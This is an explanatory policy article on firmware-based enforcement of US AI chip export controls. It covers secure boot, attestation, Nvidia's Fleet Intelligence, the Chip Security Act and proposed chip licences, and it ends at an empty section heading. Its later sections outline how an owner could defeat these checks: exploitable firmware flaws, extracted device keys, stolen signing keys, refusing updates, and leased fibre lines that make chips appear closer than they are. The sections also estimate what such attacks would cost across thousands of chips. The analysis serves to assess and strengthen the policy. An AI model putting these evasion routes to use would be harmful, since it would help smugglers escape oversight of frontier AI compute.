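# Firmware compromise and the enforcement of AI compute rules through chips

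## How an AI chip starts up, proves what it runs and can be restricted

Training and running large AI models takes specialised processors, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Several governments want rules about who may use this computing power and for what. Chips are an attractive place to apply such rules because they have to be manufactured and only a handful of firms design and make the best ones, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset in seconds. Rules aimed at these chips would also affect little else, since high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to figures cited in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

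The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips, above all to China. But once a chip has left the country, exporters and officials have no reliable way to find out who holds it, as the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). One proposed remedy is to build part of the enforcement into the chip, so that it could prove its identity, help show roughly where it is, or stop computing without a licence. These functions all depend on secret keys and on firmware, the software that runs a device's internal controllers beneath the operating system. Outsiders can inspect neither, and the machines are on the premises of the party being checked. An owner who altered the firmware might keep sending the regulator reports that look normal.

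A Commerce Department official might receive a signed message claiming that a particular GPU is in Malaysia and runs approved firmware. Both the location and the message are realistic. In a smuggling case that CNAS recounted, the smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to use a tool that verifies the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

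For the official to believe what the message says about the firmware, the key that signed the message must exist only in that chip. The code that examined the firmware must itself be genuine, and it must have passed on what it found. Somebody must keep a correct list of approved versions, and the approved version must have no flaw that would let the owner take over after the check. The claim about Malaysia needs all of this and also evidence from outside the chip, because a GPU in a server rack can't read its own location. That evidence usually comes from servers at known locations that time the chip's signed replies. The official's confidence in the message therefore depends on what happens inside the chip from the moment it gets power.

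### From power-on to a signed report

The first code the chip runs is the boot ROM. The manufacturer fixes it in the silicon, so neither the owner nor the manufacturer can change it later. The boot ROM and the keys it relies on normally serve as the chip's root of trust, the component whose correctness is assumed and from which all later checks start. Nothing on the chip checks the boot ROM itself. Any mistake in its code stays in every chip of that design for as long as the chip is in use.

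The boot ROM's main job is to load the next piece of code and check its digital signature to decide whether to run it. Before releasing a firmware file, the manufacturer computes a short fingerprint of it, which changes if even one bit of the file changes, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The chip holds the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not make them. If the signature is valid, the chip runs the firmware, which can then verify the next piece in the same way. This procedure is called secure boot. Nvidia writes and signs all the firmware and microcode on its H100 data-centre GPU, and the chip verifies them before they execute, as Nertney (2023) explained in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, an Nvidia white paper.

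A signature shows who released the code and whether anyone has changed it since. Genuine firmware may still contain a programming error that lets an attacker take control while it runs, and secure boot cannot prevent this because it checks firmware only at start-up. Only the manufacturer can write and sign the firmware, but the owner decides when, or whether, to install a new version.

Microcode is updatable code at an even lower level, inside the processor itself. It defines how some of the processor's instructions behave, so whoever changes it can change the results that other software gets from those instructions, including software that performs security checks. The GPU maker supplies the GPU's microcode. The server also has a central processor (CPU), usually from Intel or AMD, and only the CPU maker can properly sign its microcode. Whether Washington can trust a message from a GPU in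 a server may therefore depend on how careful two or three manufacturers are.

Manufacturers use fuses, which are bits that the chip can write only once, to store information that must differ from chip to chip or stay the same for a chip's whole life. Fuses hold identities and keys, and can also hold factory-set limits on what the chip may do. The manufacturer controls the fuses in the factory, and its signed firmware can write more of them later, notably for rollback protection.

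Chips need rollback protection because firmware signatures do not expire. Suppose version 5 of some firmware has a flaw that the manufacturer repairs in version 6. Version 5 still carries a valid signature, so without this protection an owner who wanted the flaw back could load the older file. To prevent this, the chip keeps a counter that can only increase, often in fuses, and refuses any firmware numbered below it. However, the counter increases only when the newer firmware is installed, so an owner who never installs version 6 can keep running version 5. This gap matters a good deal for governance and is one reason CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) recommended a hardened security module that would block a chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date.

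Once approved firmware is running, the chip can start to prove facts about itself to others, using a device key, a secret unique to that chip. Nertney wrote that Nvidia burns a private key into the fuses of each H100 at the factory, keeps the public half, and destroys all other copies of the private half. Outsiders have to trust that Nvidia destroyed them. Nvidia signs a certificate containing the public half, so anyone who receives a message from the chip can follow the chain of certificates up to Nvidia and confirm that the company made the device.

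Attestation is a signed report by a device of its identity and of the firmware it is running. On the H100 it goes roughly as follows:

1. The party that wants the report generates a random number and sends it to the chip. The number is new each time, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a fresh one.
2. The chip assembles its measurements, which are fingerprints of the firmware and settings in use, adds the random number and signs the whole. It signs with an attestation key that it derives at each full reset, and the device key vouches for that key with a certificate.
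3. The verifier confirms the signature and the random number, follows the certificates up to Nvidia, and looks up whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.
4. The verifier compares the measurements with reference measurements that Nvidia publishes for that GPU model and driver version. If they match, the chip passes.

The last step determines which firmware counts as approved, so it gives a great deal of power to whoever keeps the reference list. Nvidia described in May 2026 how this works in the tracking tool it now wants foreign cloud providers to use. A program on the server collects evidence from the GPU and forwards it to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares it with manifests that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia writes the firmware, keeps the list and judges the result, so an official who sees only the verdict relies on the company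 at every stage. The official also relies on the rules for judging the evidence. Nertney mentions a policy step in which a chip may be accepted despite some mismatched measurements if the verifier already knows the reason. That is sensible for a company checking its own machines, but a regulator would want to set the policy itself.

All of this takes place inside a host, the server with its CPU and operating system in which the AI chip sits. The owner controls the host's software, and the chip's reports normally pass through it. Most server boards also carry a management controller (BMC), a small separate computer with its own memory and network connection. Someone logged in to the BMC can operate the server remotely as if seated at its keyboard, switch the power, install firmware on the server and its GPUs, and read temperatures and performance counters. Nertney warned that this access "can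 be catastrophic" if it falls into the wrong hands. The server's manufacturer or a supplier writes the BMC's firmware, but the owner administers the BMC, so from the Washington official's standpoint the access may be in the wrong hands.

### What governments would ask the chips to do

The proposals fall into three families, which differ in purpose and in the parts of the chip that have to hold.

Location verification means checking roughly where a chip is, usually by timing its signed replies to servers at known places. It is meant to expose smuggling. A regulator could confirm that a chip is not in China without learning its exact address or what it is computing. It would also show which resellers and countries smuggled chips pass through, so export controls could target those instead of whole regions.

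An offline licence is a signed allowance of use that a chip checks by itself. The chip counts its work against the allowance, and without a valid licence it stops computing or slows down. This is meant to remove most of the value of a stolen or smuggled chip, because its allowance runs out and it receives no new licence. A regulator could also set conditions for the next licence, such as installing a security update or taking part in a required check.

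Limits built into the chip restrict its speed, its connections to other chips, or the kinds of work it will do, and the owner has no authority to change them. They are meant to let a customer use the chips for ordinary computing but not join thousands of them to train a frontier model, one at or near the most capable of its day. Governments could then permit sales they would otherwise have to forbid.

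Limits on connections are the most developed of these, because training the largest models requires fast links among very many chips. O'Gara and colleagues discuss two designs. In the first, the manufacturer assembles a fixed group of chips that communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. In the second, each chip checks its neighbours' cryptographic identities and limits how many it connects to. Changing that limit requires authorisation from a trusted body such as a regulator.

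An owner has to defeat a licence on every chip he means to use, but may need to compromise far fewer chips to get around a connection limit. Chips that train a model together periodically average the corrections each has calculated, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that a small number of compromised devices could carry those averages between clusters meant to be separate. An attack that is expensive per chip might therefore be affordable overall. Better methods of training over slow links would erode connection limits without any attack, although O'Gara and colleagues expect them to weaken licences and location checks less.

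Location checks work better when combined with licences. With a location check alone, a regulator can do little about an owner who unplugs the network cable. A smuggled chip and a chip in a data centre with a broken connection both fail to respond, so the regulator can't tell them apart. If the chip also needs a licence, its allowance keeps running down while it is offline. But honest owners with unreliable networks, or with data centres cut off from the internet for security, would also have to find a way to renew on time.

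### When the owner is the adversary

Firmware security normally protects a machine's owner against intruders. An intruder has to get in from outside without being noticed and may lose access at any moment. The owner wants the defences to work, so he installs the updates, locks the server room and calls the manufacturer if something looks odd. When a government uses the same chip to enforce a rule, the person with a motive to defeat the firmware is the owner, who also controls physical access to the machine. He becomes an owner-adversary. O'Gara and colleagues call this a different threat model, "in which the users themselves could be attackers". "Adversary" here follows CNAS's usage and covers anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, including a company that wants to escape a regulation, so it does not imply an enemy state.

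Such an owner has advantages that few intruders have. He can open the machine, probe its circuits, cut and restore the power, and watch how it reacts. Nobody will interrupt him, so his time is limited mainly by the chip losing value as newer ones appear. O'Gara and colleagues assume a working life of about three years. A company with ten thousand GPUs can also destroy a few dozen in a laboratory while learning how they work, and the losses need not stand out, because chips in large clusters fail at a noticeable rate anyway. The equipment is getting easier to obtain, as prices fall for scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and for focused ion beams, which can modify them. However, shrinking circuits and more complicated packaging make any particular part of the chip harder to find and reach.

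Patching is also much less effective when the chip's owner is the adversary. Normally, a manufacturer that discovers a flaw publishes a fix, and most owners install it because the flaw endangers them. An adversarial owner benefits from the flaw and may learn of it from the announcement of the fix.

Among products already on sale, confidential computing addresses the problem closest to the regulator's. It is a set of hardware features meant to keep code and data from whoever operates the machine. A bank that rents a cloud server, for example, can use it to keep the cloud company from reading the bank's data. Nertney writes that the H100's design addresses basic physical attacks, such as inserting a device into a connector to record traffic, but puts sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. Nvidia leaves the memory in the chip's package unencrypted because it considers that memory secure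 against common physical tools. These choices are reasonable when the operator is a large cloud company that would lose its customers if caught spying, but much less reassuring when the operator is a smuggler. The operator's own software, or the BMC, also switches the H100's confidential mode on and off, which suits a cloud company but not a regulator.

How much protection a chip needs depends on who owns it. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. In the first, a well-known cloud provider with much to lose would spend little on cheating and would fear getting caught. In the second, a firm or government that secretly plans to break an agreement it has signed might spend heavily but would still need to hide the evidence. In the third, a buyer who has already smuggled chips into a prohibited country will spend whatever it takes and has little fear of getting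 caught.

Hardware can be tamper-resistant, meaning that it is hard to alter, or tamper-evident, meaning that altering it leaves traces an inspector can find. Tamper evidence may be enough against someone who cheats secretly, provided that inspectors visit. It does nothing against a smuggler, because no inspector will ever see the chip, so only tamper resistance can help. CNAS judged in 2024 that commercial versions of the relevant technologies were not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

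The table below sets out what an owner-adversary gains if each layer gives way.

| Layer | Who controls it | What the owner-adversary gains if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | Chip manufacturer, once, before sale | Can run his own code ahead of every later check, on all chips of that design, with no patch possible |
| Chip firmware | Manufacturer writes and signs it; owner installs it | Can change usage counts, limits or reports until a fix exists and the chip loads it |
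| Device key | Manufacturer, at the factory; afterwards it should never leave the chip | Can sign reports in that chip's name from another machine, in another country |
| Host software | Owner, from the start | Can block, delay or reroute messages and falsify anything that the chip does not sign |
| Management controller | Server maker writes its firmware; owner administers it | Can reset the server, load old or altered firmware where the chip permits it, and falsify inventories and sensor readings |
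| Manufacturer's signing key | Manufacturer | Can make firmware that every chip trusting that key accepts as genuine |

The rows differ in how many chips a compromise affects. A stolen device key lets the owner impersonate one chip, and the manufacturer can revoke that chip's certificate once somebody notices, for instance because the same identity appears in two places. The owner would have to extract a thousand keys to hide a thousand smuggled chips this way. A flaw in the boot ROM or a leaked signing key affects every chip of the design, including those of owners who had no part in finding the flaw or obtaining the key.

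Host software does not have to be compromised to be a threat, because the chip's owner controls it from the day of delivery. A regulator has to assume that the owner will use that control to evade the rules. Designers therefore put the device key and the firmware checks inside the chip, so that the host can pass on a signed report but cannot forge one. Anything the host adds to the report, such as the name of the data centre or the number of chips in the room, is an unverified claim by the owner.

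## What US law and Nvidia's tracking tool ask chips to prove

The Chip Security Act is the main attempt in Congress to make exporters show that AI chips sold abroad have not ended up in China or another forbidden country. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 8 May 2025. His bill, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Commerce would also have had a year to study stronger measures, including ways to check what a chip is computing and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. A week later, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House bill with seven co-sponsors from both parties, according to U.S. Congress records.

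Cotton's bill defined a chip security mechanism in one line, as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". The House kept that line and added examples, and the examples changed what the Act demands. The fullest official text to appear before this month's agreement is the one that Huizenga offered to the House defence bill on 28 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It lists four kinds of mechanism:

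- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements by a company with headquarters in the United States, by its subsidiary, or by another entity that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips;
- "ping-based location verification", in which a chip replies to a trusted server at a known place;
- any other mechanism, or combination, that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

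The company statements that the amendment calls "attestations" are assurances from people, unrelated to the reports that a chip signs with its own key. Commerce needs to choose only one of the options, so it could carry out the whole Act without receiving a signed message from a GPU.

Public descriptions of the Act tend to miss this. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs it, summed it up as "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", as quoted by Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland. Her summary fits the bill of May 2025 but not what followed.

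| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House committee version, March 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main demand | Location verification on each covered chip | A mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations to Congress |
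| Deadline for the demand | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Commerce must require them within 180 days | Commerce's final rule must require them | Commerce's final rule may require them |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the March version 42 to 0, according to *Chip Security Act* on the bill tracker FastDemocracy. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) blamed the longer deadlines on pressure from the chip industry, though without direct evidence. The industry had called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable.

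On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to put the Act into the annual defence bill. This was the last approval negotiators needed, according to Eastland, whose sources said the chip bills had undergone minimal changes. Negotiators had not yet released the final text but expected to within days. Both chambers still have to pass the package, as Congress has done every year for half a century. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers circulated revised versions of the chip bills in November, when a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive had increased support for them, so the final wording may differ from June's.

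### How strong "reliable verification" has to be

The June amendment does not define "reliable". It does not set an error rate, describe an attacker or specify how much it should cost to cheat. It limits Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, so the first mechanisms have to work with chips and methods that already exist.

The amendment also says that the Act does not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which stops a device from working outside a permitted area), or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The Act would not apply to chips inside the United States, to CPUs, or to chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Commerce could still go further under other laws, because a separate clause preserves its existing powers. But the amendment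 drops a requirement in Cotton's bill to study ways to alter the function of smuggled chips.

Of CNAS's three settings, the wording best fits the one with a minimally adversarial owner. Company statements count only where the company keeps "continuous and sufficiently secure control" of the chips, including their repair and disposal. In practice, this means a large American cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad.

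Audits can also catch an owner who cheats in secret, but how often they do depends on when inspectors come. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, noticed that the text calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. A second visit would have exposed the smuggler in the CNAS case, but the chips would already have been in China.

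A smuggler who doesn't expect an in-person inspection can respond to a location ping in two ways. He can let the chip go silent, which Commerce may require the exporter to report after allowing "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism. Or he can make the chip appear to be somewhere else by defeating its key, its firmware or the timing check. The amendment lets the reporting rule also cover attempts to "disable, spoof, falsify, manipulate, mislead, or circumvent" a mechanism. However, exporters can only report tampering that someone has noticed, and a chip with a successfully forged location appears to be working normally.

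The cost of such a forgery matters most to a smuggler with thousands of chips. The amendment requires Commerce to estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms at scale, but that assessment is due two years after enactment, a year after Commerce must impose the first mechanisms.

All this implies a fairly low level of security, good enough to detect careless smugglers and keep reputable firms honest. That choice is defensible because the Act aims to detect diversion, not to stop a diverted chip from working. If a thousand chips in one building stop responding, that is useful evidence even if a skilled attacker could have faked their replies. Commerce may also vary the mechanisms by region and party. It could accept a yearly statement from an American cloud company and demand pings and surprise visits from a firm newly registered in Malaysia.

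If the president signs the defence bill this December, Commerce would have to report to Congress on possible mechanisms by about July 2027, propose regulations by about September and have the requirement in force by December 2027. Enhanced mechanisms could take until December 2030, based on Rehman's count of up to four years. By about then, a chip exported in 2027 would have reached the end of the three-year working life that O'Gara and colleagues assume. The requirement applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so a chip already abroad that never legally changes hands would escape it. Commerce would have a separate power to verify and record the ownership and location of those chips, but no duty to use it.

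The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export-control office, would also gain few people to do the checking. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the March version would add work for ten full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million up to 2031. They would finish the regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and write the reports to Congress. The estimate does not include inspecting data centres or running servers that time a chip's replies, so exporters and their customers would presumably do most of that work and give BIS the results.

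### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a product for part of this job, called Fleet Intelligence. It presented the product in December 2025 as an optional service for data-centre operators to monitor the temperature, power use and faults of their GPUs. Nvidia said then that customers would install it themselves, that it could read data from the GPU but not change anything on it, and that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The service became generally available in May 2026, at no charge.

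The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each GPU server. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, so the customer can see what it collects. The agent gathers data on the server, the GPUs, the links between them and the network, and streams it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The service shows the customer an inventory of the fleet, sorted into groups of machines that the customer enrolled as sharing a location. Nvidia's attestation service checks the firmware daily or on demand.

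However, Nvidia supports attestation in Fleet Intelligence only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service also monitors the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, but does not check its firmware this way. An H100 can sign reports for confidential computing, as Nertney described, so Nvidia has apparently chosen not to use that ability in Fleet Intelligence. An auditor who uses the service to inspect H100s therefore relies on software that the owner controls.

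Location is less well documented than firmware. The introduction to Nvidia's documentation says the service monitors inventory, integrity and health, but does not mention location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported that the system uses server telemetry and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorised sites. Nvidia had told Reuters earlier that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling, according to Infobae. Export rules usually require knowing only the country. But a delay shows where a particular chip is only if that chip signed the reply. Otherwise it shows the location of whichever computer answered in the chip's name. Nvidia has not explained which of these it measures.

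The requirement Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 covers "non-US Neocloud providers", foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. Nvidia says the tool "enables customers to verify" their chips, so the customer does the verifying and BIS audits the customer. Nvidia also promised to continue visiting customers' sites after delivery, which does not depend on the chip.

Nvidia did not say in the announcement how it would enforce the requirement. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that the company disclosed no procedures or penalties, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) found neither a start date nor the method for verifying location in audits. Nvidia has commercial leverage because it decides whom it supplies. According to a report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia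 tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, it had already made monitoring a condition of official partner status for cloud providers in Southeast Asia.

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but it gave no breakdown by country or generation, so it is unclear how many are abroad or how many can attest to their firmware. By comparison, Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers alone, though none had shipped by then. The Fleet Intelligence total also includes only chips that operators have enrolled, and the chips that matter most to BIS are those that nobody enrols. A shell company that orders through a reseller, like the one in the CNAS case, might never come to Nvidia's attention as a cloud provider.

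Commerce would decide whether Fleet Intelligence satisfies the Act. The tool's delay measurements resemble the pings in the June amendment, which calls for a "trusted landmark server" and "secure software- or firmware-enabled mechanisms". Signed firmware checks support the case that it meets the second condition on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but that case is much weaker on Hopper chips. Inspectors could also use an inventory made with the tool as evidence in an on-site audit, comparing the list with the machines there. The tool would need to prove far less for that purpose.

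Neither the tool's location data nor the Act's main requirement would show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent time on GPUs that have never left Malaysia. In November, Commerce addressed this with a separate rule on remote access.

### Foster's plan for chips that need a licence

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the Act's original co-sponsors, plans to introduce a stricter bill next year, according to Infobae's account of an interview with *MIT Technology Review*. The bill would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. Under the current Act, officials could learn that a chip had gone to China but could do nothing to the chip.

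Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the Act's location requirements, though they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not confirm this. Even if his account is accurate, it concerns only location checks and gives little reason to think that today's chips could enforce a licence.

The idea is close to the operating licence that CNAS described in 2024. Foster's text will have to specify whether the chip checks the licence by itself, as an offline licence requires, or contacts a server each time. It would also have to depart from the June amendment's approach to kill switches, because a chip that stops when its licence lapses loses functionality.

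Mistakes also do more harm under a licence. If a location check wrongly reports a chip as missing, somebody has to call or visit, but if a licence check fails by mistake, an honest customer's machine stops. A smuggler also has more reason to pay for an attack than under a law that only requires location checks, because breaking the licence check restores full use of his chip.

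## The case for relying on security features already in the chips

The kind of licence Foster wants needs a chip that can enforce it, and the Chip Security Act needs a dependable way to locate chips. Some supporters of such rules would wait for better hardware. Others would start now, because chips already on sale have secure boot, rollback protection and device keys, which a software or firmware update could put to use. They admit that a well-equipped laboratory could defeat the resulting safeguards, but argue that the people evading export controls are mostly smugglers, who would have to defeat them on thousands of chips. They also argue that officials today know almost nothing about where exported chips end up.

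### What the existing features can do

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, designed an offline licence that a manufacturer could deliver entirely as firmware. The design needs secure boot, rollback protection and memory that the owner can't rewrite, where the chip can record used licences. He concluded that the H100 probably has all three. Nvidia's product brief describes secure boot and rollback protection, and Petrie inferred that the chip has secure memory because it must keep its rollback counter somewhere safe. He couldn't tell how much of that memory was free for recording licences. An outsider can learn from such documents that the features exist, but not how well Nvidia built them.

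Petrie's rough estimate was three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version. In the best case, deployment could come within twelve months. He compared the licence check with the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, and thought the check would probably be simpler because the chip would not have to distinguish between kinds of work.

Purpose-built hardware would take two to four years. Smugglers took an estimated 140,000 advanced AI chips, worth $5–7 billion, to China in 2024, according to *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a briefing from CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety. At that rate, they would take another 280,000 to 560,000 before the hardware was ready. Starting with firmware would also let regulators build the legal framework and approval process early, because Petrie's licences would have the same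 format on the later hardware.

New chips could leave the factory with the licensing firmware installed and the rollback counter set, but chips already sold are a harder problem because only their owners can update them. Petrie would have governments compel the update where the law allows. Otherwise, governments could make it a condition for easy approval of future purchases, or manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. These incentives would work on a cloud company in Tokyo that wants more chips next year, but not on the owners of chips already smuggled into China, who have no warranty to lose.

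Location checks need less from the chip. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* describes them as an extension of the attestation that Nvidia already markets for confidential computing, and quotes Nvidia's statement that a software version is "technically feasible to develop". *The Chip Security Act* (2025), an article by the American think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reports that a small team of generalist software engineers built a demonstration on an H100 in a few weeks using off-the-shelf software. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reported that Nvidia's own location software also uses the GPU's confidential-computing features.

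Trade associations object that nobody has validated chip location verification at a global scale. CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because the same associations oppose the deployment that would validate it. That reply is fair on feasibility. But the H100 demonstration shows only that a cooperative owner can prove roughly where a chip is, because its builders were not trying to deceive the system.

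*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, says the scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Another IAPS estimate, cited in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, is 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, since $1 million spread over three years would pay for only 13 servers. Renting existing cloud servers, as the H100 demonstration did, might lower the cost. Either way, cost is a minor objection, because even $12.5 million is at most 0.25% of the estimated value of the chips smuggled in 2024.

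Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared pings with physical inspections, the two methods they judged best. They found pings more cost-effective and concluded that the best system would probably combine them with a small number of inspections.

### Smugglers and their customers

Known smuggling cases support the claim that the usual opponent is not a laboratory. A Houston businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 GPUs. The scheme relied on falsified shipping records and shell transactions, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. On 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested a man accused of sending China more than $300 million of GPU servers with paperwork for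 Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). The American non-profit C4ADS (2026) mapped smuggling routes that used university purchases, shipment through Southeast Asia and layers of corporate ownership.

None of these accounts describes anyone attacking a chip, but the smugglers had no reason to. The chips worked normally wherever they were, so false paperwork was enough. The cases are therefore weak evidence of what smugglers would do, or pay others to do, if the chips had a check to defeat. The smugglers' customers may also have more technical skill than they do. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* summarises C4ADS's finding that some of the institutions buying restricted chips have ties to China's defence and intelligence sectors.

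IAPS gives conflicting views on how much security is needed against smugglers. It classes international shell companies as covertly adversarial, and says that stopping such opponents requires "exceptionally secure software and/or hardware". Later, it judges that imperfect location checks would probably deter them anyway, because a cheater would struggle to keep every chip's apparent position plausible all the time. The risk of being caught would worry a company with a reputation or a long-term business to protect, but a shell company has neither. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smugglers' shell companies typically relabel the chips, ship them on to China and disappear.

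### What it costs to defeat ten thousand chips

One chip is of little use for training a frontier model, so an attack matters mainly if the attacker can repeat it cheaply on thousands of chips. Petrie prioritised defending against these scalable attacks. He conceded that his design could not stop physical attacks, but thought they might require expensive equipment and be difficult to apply reliably to thousands of chips. The Foundation for American Innovation concedes that location software is easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but expects it to deter large data-centre projects, which would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

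A simple formula helps to test this argument. Suppose an attack has a one-off cost F, for research, equipment and a working method, and then costs v for each of N chips. The cost per chip is

F/N + v

For example, using invented figures, suppose the one-off cost F is $2 million, the number of chips N is 10,000 and the additional cost per chip v is $500. The one-off cost is then $200 a chip and the total is $700 a chip. That is about 2% of the price of a $30,000 chip, which is too little to deter most smugglers.

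If a technician has to work on each chip individually, at a cost of $5,000, and one chip in five is ruined in the process, the smuggler has to buy and treat 12,500 chips to end up with 10,000 working ones. Per working chip, the treatment costs $6,250, the ruined chips add $7,500, and the one-off cost adds $200. The total is $13,950, or 47% of the price of a chip.

The work also takes time. If one technician can treat one chip a day, the job takes fifty technicians a working year, during which the chips lose value. Any of those technicians might also report the smuggling. The Foundation for American Innovation backs a separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would pay people who report smuggling 10 to 30% of the fines collected.

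The table extends the illustration to other quantities and adds a firmware flaw that costs $5 million to find and $5 per chip to use. All the inputs are invented.

| Attack | Cost per chip for 100 chips | For 10,000 chips | For 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable modification (F = $2 million, v = $500) | $20,500 | $700 | $520 |
| Delicate work that destroys one chip in five (F = $2 million) | $33,750 | $13,950 | $13,770 |
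| Firmware flaw (F = $5 million, v = $5) | $50,005 | $505 | $55 |

A high one-off cost of attack is a good defense against somebody with a hundred chips, but it hardly protects against somebody with ten thousand. Grunewald told Transformer that smuggled shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 at a time. For the largest shipments, only a high cost per chip is a real obstacle. Petrie's point that physical attacks are unreliable therefore matters more than his point that the equipment is expensive.

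### One flaw for every chip

The same formula counts against the position when the attack is on firmware. A skilled team might need many months to find a usable flaw, but each additional chip then takes little more time than loading a file. A stolen signing key works the same way. Whoever finds the flaw can also sell the method to every smuggler, so N is no longer limited to the chips that one smuggler holds. Spread over the 140,000 chips estimated for 2024, a one-off cost of $2 million comes to about $14 a chip. If somebody publishes the flaw, later smugglers don't pay the one-off cost.

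Some ways of cheating a location check also have a cost that can be shared across many chips, and they require no attack on the chip itself. IAPS notes that an owner can lease a private fibre line, which carries signals faster than the public internet and so makes chips seem closer to a server than they are. Its example is a chip in the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad made to appear to be in Gdansk, about 100 kilometres away. The lease would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Over three years, that is between $28 and $421 per chip for 10,000 chips, and the line might carry the replies of many more. A faster line can't make a distant chip look local, however, because no signal travels faster than light.

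The case for existing features therefore depends on the firmware having no flaw that an owner can exploit cheaply and repeatedly, or on the manufacturer closing such a flaw before many owners use it. Petrie acknowledged that one vulnerable release would be enough to defeat enforcement, because rollback protection does not stop an owner who never installs the fix. He proposed testing every release thoroughly and raising the rollback counter after every fix. Withholding new licences from owners who don't update would put pressure on those who still need licences, but not on those who have already used the flaw to switch off the licence check.

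Petrie also conceded that anyone with the regulator's secret key could write valid licences for any chip, so he suggested requiring signatures from several regulators, or from two-thirds of them. He proposed no similar safeguard for the manufacturer's signing key, and noted that an employee could also be induced to introduce a backdoor. Because chip makers might put low cost and customer convenience first, he wanted independent auditors and testers. He also wanted rewards for researchers who privately report flaws, which would at least give them a lawful way to sell what they find.

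Location checks also depend on each chip keeping its device key secret, and IAPS left many questions about this to future research. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an owner with physical access might be able to extract the keys. They propose identifying each GPU by physical peculiarities of its hardware instead, a method that re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small-scale tests. If extracting a key took delicate work on every chip, the argument from scale would still hold. A software flaw that exposed the keys would be far more damaging, because an owner could exploit it across a whole data centre.

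### Imperfect information against none

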